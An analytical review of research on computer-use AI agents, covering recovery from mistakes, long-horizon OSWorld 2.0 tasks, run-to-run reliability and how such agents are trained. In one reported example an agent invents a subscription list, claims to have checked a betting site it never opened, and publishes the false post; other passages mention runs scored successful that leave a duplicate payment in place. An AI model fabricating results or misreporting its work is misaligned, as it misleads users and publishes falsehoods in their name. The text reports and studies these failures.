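Claude Sonnet 4.6's unprompted recovery rate on OSWorld was 27.0% with at most two steps but 6.4% with ten, and GPT-5.4's fell from 17.9% to 5.2%. Bang and colleagues take the decline as a sign that extra steps don't help agents recover. It could equally mean that agents with more steps fixed the mistake and then kept going. Some of the 17.86-point gain would then come from asking agents to stop at the target, which is what the test scores.

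The scoring method is also less well supported than it looks. Bang and colleagues asked people to judge cases where ReTRACE disagreed with another scoring method. People sided with ReTRACE in 82% of cases against replay alone and 63% against screenshots alone, but only 54% against GPT-5.4's opinion. With 50 cases per comparison, 54% is hardly better than chance.

Recovery is useful only if it helps agents complete more tasks. To test this, Bang and colleagues had a different model, Qwen3.6-Plus, monitor each run for errors and choose the state to return to, while the agent had to do the repair. The table gives average success on OSWorld over two runs, with the spread between them.

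| Model | Without recovery | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.27 ± 0.70% | 71.81 ± 1.51% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.88 ± 4.39% | 51.55 ± 2.54% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.76 ± 0.64% | 41.56 ± 4.14% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.25 ± 1.55% | 15.74 ± 0.65% |

Two models improved slightly and two got slightly worse, but most of the changes were no larger than the spread between runs. A bad repair can also cause new errors. After one incomplete restoration, a terminal window covered the font list, and the agent started scrolling for Times New Roman as if the list were still visible.

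Perfect repairs help more. On 83 tasks that EvoCUA-32B had failed, software returned the computer to an earlier point in the run and let the agent try again. With the same number of retries, the agent succeeded more often when it restarted from partway through than from the beginning, although the advantage shrank as the number of retries grew. A harness that saves snapshots could make such repairs on a machine it controls without any skill from the model, but it can't restore a live website or take back an email.

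### What a warning adds, and what a location adds

The deliberate mistakes in ReTRACE are easier to recognise than real ones in one respect, because the agent doesn't mistake them for correct steps. An agent that has misunderstood a task may review its work and find nothing wrong. Hu and colleagues built OS-RecoveryEval from real mistakes. Each of its 2,250 takeover states comes from a failed run, stopped between 0 and 25 steps after the decisive mistake. The team corrected unrelated earlier mistakes, so each state contains one mistake to find.

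An agent counts as aware of a mistake if its written reasoning mentions a problem in the earlier work, and as recovered if it then meets every requirement of the task. Without hints, GPT-5.5 was aware in 37.7% of its runs, the highest rate of the six models. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had the lowest rate, 19.8%.

The table shows recovery at each of the three levels of hints described earlier.

| Model | Takeover states | No hint | Warning | Location and type |
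|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69 | 21.7% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 139 | 23.7% | 30.2% | 41.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 175 | 12.0% | 18.3% | 31.4% |
| Three smaller models | 1,867 | 1.8% | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The warning alone produced about a third of the total gain, and the hints about the mistake's location and type produced the rest. For the three stronger models, finding the mistake was a bigger obstacle than suspecting one. Even with every hint, they failed in 58% to 69% of cases. Not all of these failures were failed repairs, because the agent still had to finish a long task that the same model had failed three times from the start.

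The warning and the location hint helped agents recover from different kinds of mistakes. When agents took over immediately after a mistake, they recovered from 33 slips, such as misplaced clicks, with or without the hints. The warning led to 15 more recoveries, 13 of them from misperceptions. The location led to another 23, 19 of them from planning mistakes. No agent recovered from a planning mistake without a hint. A misplaced click usually leaves something odd on the screen, but the screen can look normal after a bad plan.

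Noticing and locating a mistake doesn't help if the agent can't repair it. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on mistakes that agents had made on OSWorld. It noticed about 34% of them whether it did its own clicking or used Jedi, the clicking model described earlier. But five steps after a mistake, it completed 11.2% of the tasks alone and 29.1% with Jedi. This supports the access view, because the same model recovered far more often once it could click accurately.

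### An invented list of subscriptions

One of Hu and colleagues' examples shows how a mistake can stay hidden. The user wants the agent, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to find every recurring charge in his bank account, write a memo listing the three or four most expensive, and post a self-deprecating joke about them on a professional network. The post should also include the number of open positions he holds on a betting site.

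At step 4, the bank's bill-payment page lists seven automatic payments, but the agent opens none of them. It makes the decisive mistake at step 14, when, having looked only at the user's investments, it decides that it has dealt with the charges and leaves the bank's site. At step 32 it writes a memo with a list it has made up entirely: Adobe Creative Cloud, a gym membership, Netflix and Spotify, with prices. It saves the memo at step 54. At step 63 it copies the list into a post and adds that it has checked the betting site, which it hasn't opened. It publishes the post at step 64.

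Nothing on the screen looked wrong for those 50 steps. The memo was neat, the file saved normally, and Netflix is a common expense. To detect the mistake, the agent would have had to ask where its figures came from, and then trace them from the post to the memo to the bank to locate it.

The agent also has to repair the mistake in the right order. It must reopen the bank's site, read the seven payments, rewrite the memo and then correct the post, which other people may already have seen. If it edits only the post, the false memo stays in the user's documents.

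Such partial repairs were common. In 1,539 of the takeover states, the mistake had happened in a different application from the one on the screen. Without hints, agents went back to the original application 33% of the time. Warning them raised this to 39%, and telling them the location of the mistake raised it to 93%. But with or without hints, only about one in ten of the runs that went back recovered. Most of the states in the test come from the smaller models, so the low recovery rate may reflect their abilities more than those of GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8.

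### Training on repairs

Hu and colleagues then tried to teach recovery with a method called ReRail. They linked OSWorld tasks so that the result of one became the input of the next, and let agents fail on these longer tasks. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B then attempted to repair the failures, with up to eight tries at each of three levels of hints. If it never succeeded, the stronger GPT-5.6 Terra had one try. Hu and colleagues kept 8,577 repairs that passed an automatic check, removed the hints, and trained Qwen on them.

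Qwen had produced 78.4% of those repairs itself. It could evidently already fix many mistakes on these tasks when given enough clues and attempts, which again suggests a latent ability to repair.

Training made the model notice and repair mistakes more often without the clues. Its awareness of mistakes rose from 19.8% to 31.9%, and its recovery rate from 0.35% to 10.3%. It also completed 24.5% of ordinary tasks from the start, up from 9.2%. The copy trained on flawless work instead completed 13.8% of ordinary tasks, but its recovery rate stayed at 0.35%. Since the interface was the same throughout, this is good evidence that noticing and repairing mistakes is a trained skill.

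The trained model also took over from Kimi K3, which is much better than it is at ordinary tasks. In one run, the user had asked for his usual order from Sweetgreen, a salad chain, and Kimi had gone straight to the menu and guessed. The trained model opened the order history, compared four earlier receipts and found that a Kale Caesar appeared in half of them. Overall, it recovered from 14.9% of Kimi's mistakes, while Kimi recovered from 12.0%, a difference of only five cases in 175.

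Some of the gain may come from a habit of redoing earlier work. Every takeover state contains a mistake, so an agent that always distrusts earlier work never raises a false alarm. When Hu and colleagues left out the checks on their training tasks, the model recovered more often (13.0%) but noticed fewer mistakes and completed only 17.2% of ordinary tasks. They attribute this to the model redoing work indiscriminately.

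Bu and colleagues similarly found that too much training on reflection can hurt performance. Their small model did best on OSWorld, at 21.4%, when 10% of its training steps involved reflecting on mistakes. When the share was 30%, it scored 14.8%, which was worse than with no such steps.

ReRail didn't help with older mistakes. The trained model recovered 16.2% of the time when it took over immediately and 5.0% after 15 steps. After 20 or 25 steps, it never recovered.

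### Newer models

Most of the models in these studies had successors by December 2026. *AndroidFlux* (Lim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models on phone tasks, starting each agent either just before or just after another agent's first mistake. The mistake made almost no difference to the better models' completion rates. Gemini Flash 3.8 completed 52.3% of 65 tasks when started before the mistake and 50.8% when started after it, while GPT-5.6 Terra completed 40.0% and 43.1%. The older and smaller Qwen3-VL-8B dropped from 33.8% to 24.6%. These were fresh mistakes in fairly short tasks, so the result doesn't contradict the poor recovery from older mistakes.

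The harness made a large difference. On a slightly bigger set of 80 tasks, Gemini Flash 3.0 recovered from 27.5% of the mistakes with a basic harness and 67.5% with MobileRun, which has the model reassess and plan again. But MobileRun also raised the score on the same tasks from 40.0% to 78.8% when the model started them from the beginning. Both gains were about 40 points, so MobileRun seems to have made the model better at phone tasks in general.

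Agents that don't use a screen also recover badly from mistakes. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, that act by calling functions in other software. In one example, an agent turns on roaming for the wrong phone line and the system reports success. The best model completed 16% of recoveries alone and 27% with instructions for the repair. These rates are low partly because some mistakes couldn't be undone and, in customer-service tasks, the agent also had to tell the user about the mistake. Even so, the poor-channel view can't explain them, because the agents weren't reading a screen.

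In one group of tasks, telling agents that they had made a mistake, or where it was, barely helped, while telling them how to repair it raised the number of corrected mistakes from 10 to 70 in 228 runs. The agents in these tasks mostly lacked a workable way to fix the mistake. With repair instructions, GPT-6.1 Sol did much better than the other models, completing 13 of 18 recoveries in customer-service cases that Dokme and colleagues knew to be fixable.

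The results show that a run can count as successful even if the agent doesn't repair a mistake. In tasks that involved personal apps, 40 of 84 successful runs left the original mistake in place. One of these mistakes was a duplicate payment.

### The 20-screenshot limit

In Hu and colleagues' test, no model recovered without hints when it was 25 steps past a mistake. The harness keeps only the 20 most recent screenshots, so by then the agent can no longer see the screen where it went wrong. Hu and colleagues think this is a key reason the recovery rate fell to zero.

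For the best models, the fall in recovery from 20 to 25 steps is based on very few cases. At 20 steps, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 together recovered in 3 of 30 cases. At 25 steps, they recovered in none of their 19 takeover states (two for GPT-5.5, seven for Claude Opus 4.8 and ten for Kimi K3). If the 10% recovery rate had continued, they would still have had about a 14% chance of failing all 19 (0.9¹⁹). The five extra steps also gave each mistake more time to spread.

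If the missing screenshots are the problem, the limit comes at least partly from the harness, because its designers choose how many to keep. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* describes a harness that keeps only three. Cost is one reason for such limits, and *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026) gives another, that replaying old screenshots is "noisy". The second reason partly reflects a weakness of the models, since a person can usually ignore an irrelevant picture.

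*CausalCache* (Luo, Liao and colleagues, 2026) kept the number of old screenshots at four and changed which ones the agent saw. In the paper's example, the agent has to text an order number that it saw earlier in a shopping app, but the four latest screenshots no longer show it. Choosing older screenshots when they seemed more useful raised success on phone tasks across several apps from 19.4% to 30.6%. Success on tasks in a single app hardly changed. Luo and colleagues also trained a small addition to the model that helped it use old screenshots, so the gain didn't come from the harness alone.

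The newest models seem to make good use of a longer record. *LEAF* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 as controllers for robots that moved blocks. Astra succeeded in 45% of first attempts. Retrying raised this to 62% without memory of earlier attempts and to 86% with it. The corresponding figures for Opus 5.5 were 44%, 58% and 79%. Moving blocks is very different from office work, but the two retry conditions differ only in what the model can remember.

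But the agent with the invented subscriptions could have checked the seven payments without its old screenshot, because the bank's site still listed them. A person who had forgotten them would have looked again. The agents in Hu and colleagues' test usually didn't go back, even though most of the takeover states came early enough for the mistake to be among the last 20 screenshots. Discarding evidence is a fault of the harness, which fits the broad access view, but the model's failure to look for it again fits the sceptics' view.

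Hu and colleagues used the same screenshot limit throughout, so their results don't show how much the harness contributed to the failures. Rerunning the 25-step cases with 40 screenshots would help test this. If recovery returned to its earlier level, the harness would be the main cause. If the agents still failed, the next step would be to check whether they had reopened the bank's site.

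## Holding a task together over hundreds of steps

An agent that can't repair a mistake 25 steps after making it has many chances to fail in a task of 300 steps. XLANG Lab and its collaborators built OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, from tasks about that long. Agents that scored around 80% on the first OSWorld completed at most about a fifth of the new tasks. Poor clicking probably doesn't explain most of these failures, since the best agents now score 98% on the short office tasks that Artificial Analysis built.

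### The tasks

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 workflows. A skilled person takes a median of about 1.6 hours to complete one, and nearly 70% of them take more than an hour. According to *OSWORLD 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls (single actions, such as a click or a command) per task, compared with about 30 on the first OSWorld.

The team rejected workflows that were long only because they repeated one operation. Later steps had to depend on earlier ones, usually across several programs. Real websites change too often for a repeatable test, so the team built its own versions of 31 of them, including an email service, a bank and a chat app for workplace teams. This also let the team change the requirements halfway through a task by sending the agent a message. In some tasks the agent can ask questions of a simulated user, a language model given only a few prepared facts to answer from.

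Scripts award most of the points, and a language model awards the other 11.5%, for example by judging whether an email suits its context. Two people completed each task to confirm that it was possible. A small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks, after learning each field from tutorials, manuals and the software itself. Interviews with practitioners produced good tasks but cost too much to do often, so some workflows may reflect an outsider's idea of the job.

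### An expense claim

Steel.dev quotes the user's entire request in one task: "Please help me submit a reimbursement claim in the ExpenseFlow system." The company's guideline is already open on the screen. The agent has to read it for the account codes and the rules on attachments, then fill in an old-fashioned web portal.

The amounts are in emailed receipts and e-tickets, and the agent has to match them with charges in the user's bank account. The form also asks for employee details, which the agent has to think to look for in a claim the user filed earlier. While the agent works, a new email arrives that changes the claim, so it has to revisit decisions it has already made. One inconsistency can't be resolved from the documents, and the agent should ask the user about it. The agent then gathers the supporting documents, reviews the form and submits it.

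A competent office worker would find each of these steps easy. The agent runs into trouble when it fills in a line of the form, because it needs an account code from the guideline, an amount from a receipt and a correction from the new email, and it may have read some of these a hundred or more actions earlier.

Opus 4.7 transferred much of the evidence to the form, but details of the daily allowance and the attachments were wrong when it submitted. The team thinks agents lose such details because they store them only in their reasoning, in compressed form. This is partly habit, since the agent could have kept a list of amounts in a text file on the desktop.

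The software around the model, or harness, can encourage the habit. OpenAI says that in Codex, its coding product, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes when a conversation grows too long for it to take in at once, and can search the earlier parts. This should help when the model forgets an allowance in the expense task. Running that task with and without the notes would show how much of the forgetting comes from the harness.

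### Half the points, a fifth of the tasks

In June, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a strict completion rate of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 scored 13.0% and 49.5% on the same measures. With only 108 tasks, the margin of error on Opus's completion rate is nearly 8 points either way.

The two scores together show how far agents got on the tasks they didn't finish. A finished task contributes 100% to the partial score, so if s is the strict rate and P the partial score, the average on unfinished tasks is:

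u = (P − s) / (1 − s)

This gives 43% for Opus 4.8 and 42% for GPT-5.5. The two models got about equally far on the tasks they failed, and Opus 4.8's lead comes almost entirely from finishing more tasks.

Extra reasoning mostly raised partial scores. With maximum instead of medium thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6's partial score rose from 33.9% to 41.5%, but its strict rate fell from 9.3% to 8.3%, a difference of one task. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt and GPT-5.5 about $25. Including failed attempts, each finished task cost roughly $350 with Opus 4.8 and $200 with GPT-5.5.

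Allowing more than 500 steps would probably have added little to the scores of Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. On Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), Opus 4.7's partial score rises from 20.3% with 150 steps to 39.8% with 300 and 49.1% with 500, so it may not have levelled off. But when Opus 4.7 could send several actions at once, it needed only about half as many steps and its partial score stayed at 49%. GPT-5.5 gained nothing between 300 and 500 steps.

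### Where the long tasks went wrong

Longer tasks were much harder for the agents. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. No model in this comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any longer task. The groups are small, so the overall decline is better evidence that length matters than the zero scores are. If the longest group had 15 tasks, an agent with a 13% chance of completing each one would fail all of them about one time in eight.

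Short tasks weren't reliably easy for agents either. The team called a task easy for people if it took them under 30 minutes. It called a task easy for agents if five models averaged a partial score above 70%, and hard if they averaged below 30%. Of the tasks that were easy for people, only 11.1% were easy for agents and 44.4% were hard. The team attributes this to demands that people meet almost effortlessly, such as reacting to a moving pop-up or checking an edited video.

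This finding rests on very few tasks. The published percentages fit a split of 9 tasks that were easy for people, 61 of medium difficulty and 38 hard ones, which adds up to the full 108. If so, the 11.1% is just one of the 9 easy tasks. The five models must also have included at least one of the three weakest, which averaged about 22% on the whole test, so an average above 70% was harder to reach. The exact percentage therefore means little, but it's still surprising that agents did so badly on half-hour jobs.

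The team attributes the failures mainly to hidden state, meaning facts that the agent needs but that neither the instruction nor the current screen provides, such as the employee details in the expense task. Agents scored lowest on tasks where they had to infer such facts, track many items, reconcile conflicting sources or keep up with changes.

The scores alone are only weak evidence for this. On the ten tasks that change partway through, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had partial scores of about 45% and 46%, just three or four points below their overall averages. A task can also belong to several of these categories, so a low score doesn't show which difficulty caused it. The team therefore read individual runs and recorded whether the agent reached the difficulty and, if so, whether it failed because of it. These records also suggest that hidden state is the main obstacle.

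In one such run with purchase orders, a chat message overrides an earlier rule while the agent is reading a request, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. The agent keeps following the old rules. In another task, a student needs help with a visa application that lacks evidence of the student's finances. Weaker agents submitted the incomplete form when they should have asked for the evidence.

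Some of the lost constraints were unstated. An agent mixing audio noticed that the computer had about 398 MB of disk space left, then downloaded 372 MB of files and filled the disk. Better vision or memory wouldn't have helped, because the agent knew how little space was left and didn't act on it.

Agents also spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them. Opus 4.7 spent under 2% on recovery and about 3% on repair. The figure is hard to interpret alone, since an agent that made no mistakes would spend nothing on repairs, and the much weaker MiniMax M3 spent the most. But these agents failed most of their tasks, so they had plenty to repair. The low share fits the earlier recovery experiments, in which agents often failed to notice that anything was wrong.

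### Scores since June

Later models do much better, but it's hard to say by how much because developers have used different releases of the test, different subsets of its tasks and different grading. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its November 2026 model, gives scores on another version, OSWorld 2.1. The table groups runs that can reasonably be compared with each other.

| Conditions | Model | Strict | Partial | Source |
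|---|---|---|---|---|
| June release, run by the test's makers | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | *OSWORLD 2.0* |
| | GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | *OSWORLD 2.0* |
| Run by Snorkel AI, a partner in the test | Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Steel.dev |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Steel.dev |
| August release, offline tasks only | GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6% | OpenAI |
| | Claude Opus 5 | Not given | 70.2% | OpenAI |
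| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | 65.7% | OpenAI |
| August release, modified tasks and grading | Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Steel.dev |
| OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks only | Claude Fable 5.2 | Not given | 89.3% | Anthropic |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | Not given | 87.2% | Anthropic |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Not given | 83.5% | Anthropic |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Not given | 81.5% | Anthropic |
| | GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 79.5% | Anthropic |

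Comparisons between groups need more care. The offline subset leaves out tasks that need the internet, but it doesn't seem much easier than the full set. Opus 5 scored 70.2% on the subset and between 68% and 71% on the full set, while Sol scored about three points higher on the subset. OSWorld 2.1 appears to yield higher scores, since Fable 5.1 and Astra both score 6 or 7 points higher there than in their earlier runs. Fable 5.2's progress over Fable 5.1 is therefore better measured by the 6 points between them on the same version than by the 11 points between 77.9% and 89.3%.

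Fable 5.1's 41.7% is a high strict rate, but Anthropic changed both the tasks and the grading for that run. Snorkel AI's 31.4% for Opus 5 is a better comparison with the 20.6% from June, since both runs used maximum reasoning, batched actions and 500 steps. This comparison is also uncertain, because the 44.33% for Opus 5 mentioned earlier, from Snorkel AI's own leaderboard, is 13 points higher than the 31.4% Steel.dev lists. The tasks, settings or grading may have differed.

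Partial scores also can't substitute for strict ones. Simular AI's agent has a partial score of 73.0%, above the 68.3% that Snorkel AI measured for Opus 5, but it finishes fewer tasks (28.3%) than Opus 5 does. If Fable 5.2 averaged 62% on its unfinished tasks, as Fable 5.1 did in its modified run, its partial score of 89.3% would imply a strict rate of about 72%. If it averaged 80% on them, the strict rate would be only 47%.

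OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists better computer use among GPT-6.2's improvements. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a different test of professional workflows. Only about a third of that test's public tasks rely mainly on graphical software, so the gain may have little to do with using graphical interfaces.

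### How small errors add up

Part of the fall in scores between the two versions of OSWorld follows from the earlier formula pⁿ. With 99% reliability per step, an agent completes 74% of 30-step tasks but only 4% of 318-step tasks. It needs 99.78% reliability per step to have an even chance of completing a 318-step task.

Real scores follow this pattern surprisingly well. An agent that completes 80% of 30-step tasks is in effect about 99.3% reliable per step. At that rate it should complete about 9% of 318-step tasks, and Opus 4.7, taking one action at a time, completed 13.9%. The same per-step error rate would be enough to cause the sharp drop on OSWorld 2.0, so the drop doesn't by itself show that long tasks expose a new weakness.

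The calculation ignores that some steps are riskier than others. Suppose an agent always gets 317 steps right but has only a 14% chance of remembering to look in the user's old claim for the employee details. It would also complete 14% of its tasks. More reliable clicking wouldn't help this agent, but it would greatly help one whose errors are spread evenly across steps, even though both have the same strict score.

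One error can also cause others. A wrong account code can spoil every later line of a claim, whereas a misplaced click does no harm if the agent notices it.

### Running the same task again

Repeated runs help to show whether errors fall at random or concentrate in particular tasks. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran agents several times on each task in the first OSWorld. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the probability that k runs chosen from those n all succeeded is:

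C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Averaging the formula over all tasks gives the rate at which the agent succeeds k times in a row. An agent that passes a task in two of three runs scores two thirds on that task for k = 1 and zero for k = 3.

The table compares the measured rates with the rates independent runs would produce if every task were equally hard. The last column gives the rate after the researchers rewrote the instructions to spell out what counted as success.

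| Model | One run | Three in a row | Three in a row if independent | Three in a row, clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 34.6% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5 in the Agent S3 framework | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19.1% | 57.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13.1% | 38.2% |

The agents were far more consistent than independence implies, solving some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. Over ten runs, GPT-5 solved about 36% of the tasks every time, about 22% never, and the other 42% or so only sometimes. With a 58% chance on every task in each run, it would have solved nearly all of them at least once and almost none all ten times.

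This changes how a workflow's length affects an agent. The agent may complete a long workflow if it can do every part reliably, but it will fail, however often it tries, if there is a part it can't do. Longer workflows are more likely to include such a part, which would produce the falling completion rates on OSWorld 2.0 even without any loss of memory.

Randomness in the model's output is only part of the reason 42% succeeded some times and not others. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed that randomness, two small models improved and a third got worse, and all three were still less likely to succeed three times in a row than once. Purely cosmetic changes to the computer's environment lowered Sonnet 4.6's rate of three straight successes from 61.2% to 55.7%.

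Vague instructions mattered more for GPT-5, which gained 12 points from the clearer wording. The researchers used the checking scripts to help write that wording, so it may have included details no user would give. Still, the gain shows that some of the unreliability came from the agent guessing differently each time about what the user wanted. An agent that submits a visa form without asking about the missing evidence is also guessing what the user wants.

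### Twenty-seven hours of software work

Agents can complete much longer tasks in software. METR, whose tasks are largely software, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

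On OSWorld 2.0 in June, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished less than a quarter of the tasks that take people under 45 minutes, so their horizon there was presumably shorter than 45 minutes. METR's figure is more recent, but that explains only a little of the difference. METR finds that horizons double about every 3.6 months, which would put the best software horizon in June at around ten hours, still more than ten times the 45 minutes on OSWorld 2.0.

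Some of the remaining gap may come from how people spend the time, since an hour of filling in forms includes a lot of switching between windows, while an hour of debugging is mostly thinking. Strict completion on OSWorld 2.0 also requires passing every checkpoint. Having to work through the screen probably explains less of the gap, since GPT-5.5 worked mostly through code on that benchmark and still did badly.

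OSWorld 2.0 argues that the trend METR found in software tasks applies only partly to computer use. In that earlier work, agents' success depended mainly on how long a task took people. On OSWorld 2.0, longer tasks took agents more steps, but their success also depended on what they had to perceive and when they had to react.

Feedback is probably a large part of the explanation too. A broken program often fails visibly when the agent runs it, while an expense portal may accept the wrong daily allowance without warning. Repairing nine in ten mistakes helps as much as making a tenth as many, so an agent that gets an error message after most of its mistakes can work far longer than an equally careful one that doesn't.

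A model that can finish a day's programming must be able to keep track of a goal and a set of constraints for a long time, at least when files and tests help it. That makes it hard to maintain what some sceptics suggested in 2024, that models lack long-horizon coherence in general. The gap does support Patel's and Karpathy's warning that programming is a special case.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues have some direct evidence about feedback, although only on short tasks. They let agents retry a failed task up to five times, either telling them only that they had failed or also having a simulated user explain what was wrong. Kimi's three-in-a-row rate was 63.4% with the explanation and 49.6% without it, compared with 63.2% and 55.7% for GPT-5 and 70.6% and 66.8% for Sonnet 4.6. Kimi, the weakest of the three models, gained the most. However, the simulated user had access to the checker's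 verdict, whereas an employee handing over an expense claim wouldn't know it was wrong until the accounts department sent it back.

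## Whether access or training produced the gains

With screenshots and a limit of 15 steps, Claude scored 14.9% on OSWorld in October 2024 and 42.9% on the repaired version a year later. A higher step limit does little by itself. Yutori lists Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B at 4.4% with 15 steps and 5.0% with 100.

So the models must have improved, through better general training, practice with computers, or both. In 2016, OpenAI had given a good interface to models with almost no general training or practice with computers.

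### A screen and mouse without prior knowledge

OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) gave learning programs the screen, keyboard and mouse of a remote computer. It launched with about a thousand environments, most of them simple browser games. OpenAI hoped to train a single agent that could use its experience to master unfamiliar programs quickly.

This access was faster than today's. Over the public internet, an agent reacted in about 150 milliseconds, compared with roughly 250 for a person and several seconds for many current models. After an hour of training, an agent scored +17 out of 21 at a sped-up version of Pong, while people scored −11.

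Results were much worse on some browser tasks. OpenAI's 80 small practice tasks ranged from clicking a particular button to replying to a message in an imitation email program. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) extended this work to tasks on the internet.

*Learning to Navigate the Web* describes a flight-booking task with about 100 page elements and more than 14 million possible instructions. If the reward requires picking three particular elements in the right order, an agent that picks at random earns it once in a million attempts.

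OpenAI found that Universe's agents could do some of these browser tasks after copying human demonstrations. This fits Karpathy's later view that the agents had needed prior knowledge more than a better interface.

### How developers train a computer-use model

Developers now build computer-use agents from models already trained on vast amounts of text and images. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team and XLANG Lab, describes the training that follows in unusual detail.

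Training starts with broad practice on interfaces, using records of agents at work and screenshots labelled with the positions of controls. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a collection of more than four million recorded steps for this stage.

The model then learns to copy demonstrations of complete tasks. A raw recording can contain thousands of tiny mouse movements, so Wang and colleagues, who built OpenCUA, merged the recorded input into single actions such as a click or a typed string. They paired each action with the screen just before it. For clicks, they used the screen from before the mouse began to move, because otherwise the pointer would already be on the correct button and show the model where to click. They didn't train the model to repeat the mistaken steps in the recordings.

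Next, the model practises on simulated computers. Each task needs a starting state that software can restore and a way to check the result. For the earlier spreadsheet task, a script would open the saved file and check that cell C7 contains 4150. The Qwen team built about 40,000 tasks and could run tens of thousands of simulated computers at once. For long workflows, it checked each phase separately and used the finished state of one phase as the starting state of the next.

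The model attempts each task several times, and the training method compares the results. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + δ)

Here r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose two of eight attempts earn 1 and the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

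If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Universe's agents had much the same problem. Earlier training makes a first success far more likely. A model that succeeds one time in twenty has a 34% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, while the random clicker's chance is eight in a million. The Qwen team kept only tasks that the model solved at least once, but not every time, in eight trial runs.

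After each round, the team collected new demonstrations for tasks the model still couldn't do. It then trained a fresh copy of the model on the improved set of demonstrations and chose new practice tasks for that copy.

This method needs a reliable check, and *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) points out that many real tasks have no machine-readable success criteria. Developers can use a language model as the judge instead, but it can be fooled, as Karpathy described.

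### Scores before and after training

OpenCUA, by Wang and colleagues, shows that training on demonstrations alone, without reinforcement learning, can greatly improve a model's computer use. OpenCUA-72B scored 45.0% on the repaired OSWorld, against 5.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general model of the same size and probably the one it started from. Both models used only screenshots and were allowed 100 steps per task.

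Under the same conditions, a 72-billion-parameter version of ByteDance's UI-TARS scored 27.1%, and the later UI-TARS-2 scored 53.1%. The two models may have different base models, so better general training could explain part of the gain.

*Qwen-CUA* compares the new model with Qwen3.7, a general Alibaba model that could already use a computer. Both saw only screenshots and used a mouse and keyboard.

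| Test | Qwen3.7 | Qwen-CUA |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 73.3% | 86.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0, strict completion | 2.5% | 18.5% |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial score | 22.5% | 48.4% |
| ScienceBoard (research software) | 35.5% | 64.5% |
| MacAgentBench (Mac programs) | 57.1% | 69.2% |
| Gym-Anything (over 200 programs) | 33.1% | 46.3% |
| WebArena (imitation websites) | 46.2% | 64.2% |

The gains on other tests matter because XLANG Lab both maintains OSWorld and helped build the model, and some training tasks copy OSWorld 2.0's simulated user. But the Qwen team also trained the model on professional and scientific software, so the other tests may include programs it had already used.

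Model size seems to explain much less of the gains than training does. Applying the same training to a model with over a trillion parameters, instead of 397 billion, raised strict completion on OSWorld 2.0 from 18.5% to 21.2%. The last round of trial and reward also added little, raising the score on a separate set of tasks from 73.4% to 77.0%. Most of the improvement came earlier, from some mixture of demonstrations, previous rounds and the base model.

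The Qwen team also tested the effect of more access by giving both models a command line as well as the screen on MyPCBench, whose tasks involve one person's files and accounts. Both needed about a quarter fewer turns, but Qwen3.7's score fell from 51.6% to 41.8% and Qwen-CUA's from 58.7% to 55.1%. The team thinks the scores fell because the models hadn't learned when to switch between the command line and the screen.

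### What the other laboratories have disclosed

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have said much less. Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025) calls it "a specialized model built on Gemini 2.5 Pro's capabilities". OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's skill to reinforcement learning and targeted practice, and Anthropic described Claude's early training on a few simple programs. None of these accounts gives a score for the same model before and after computer-use training, so outsiders can't separate the effect of that training from that of a better general model.

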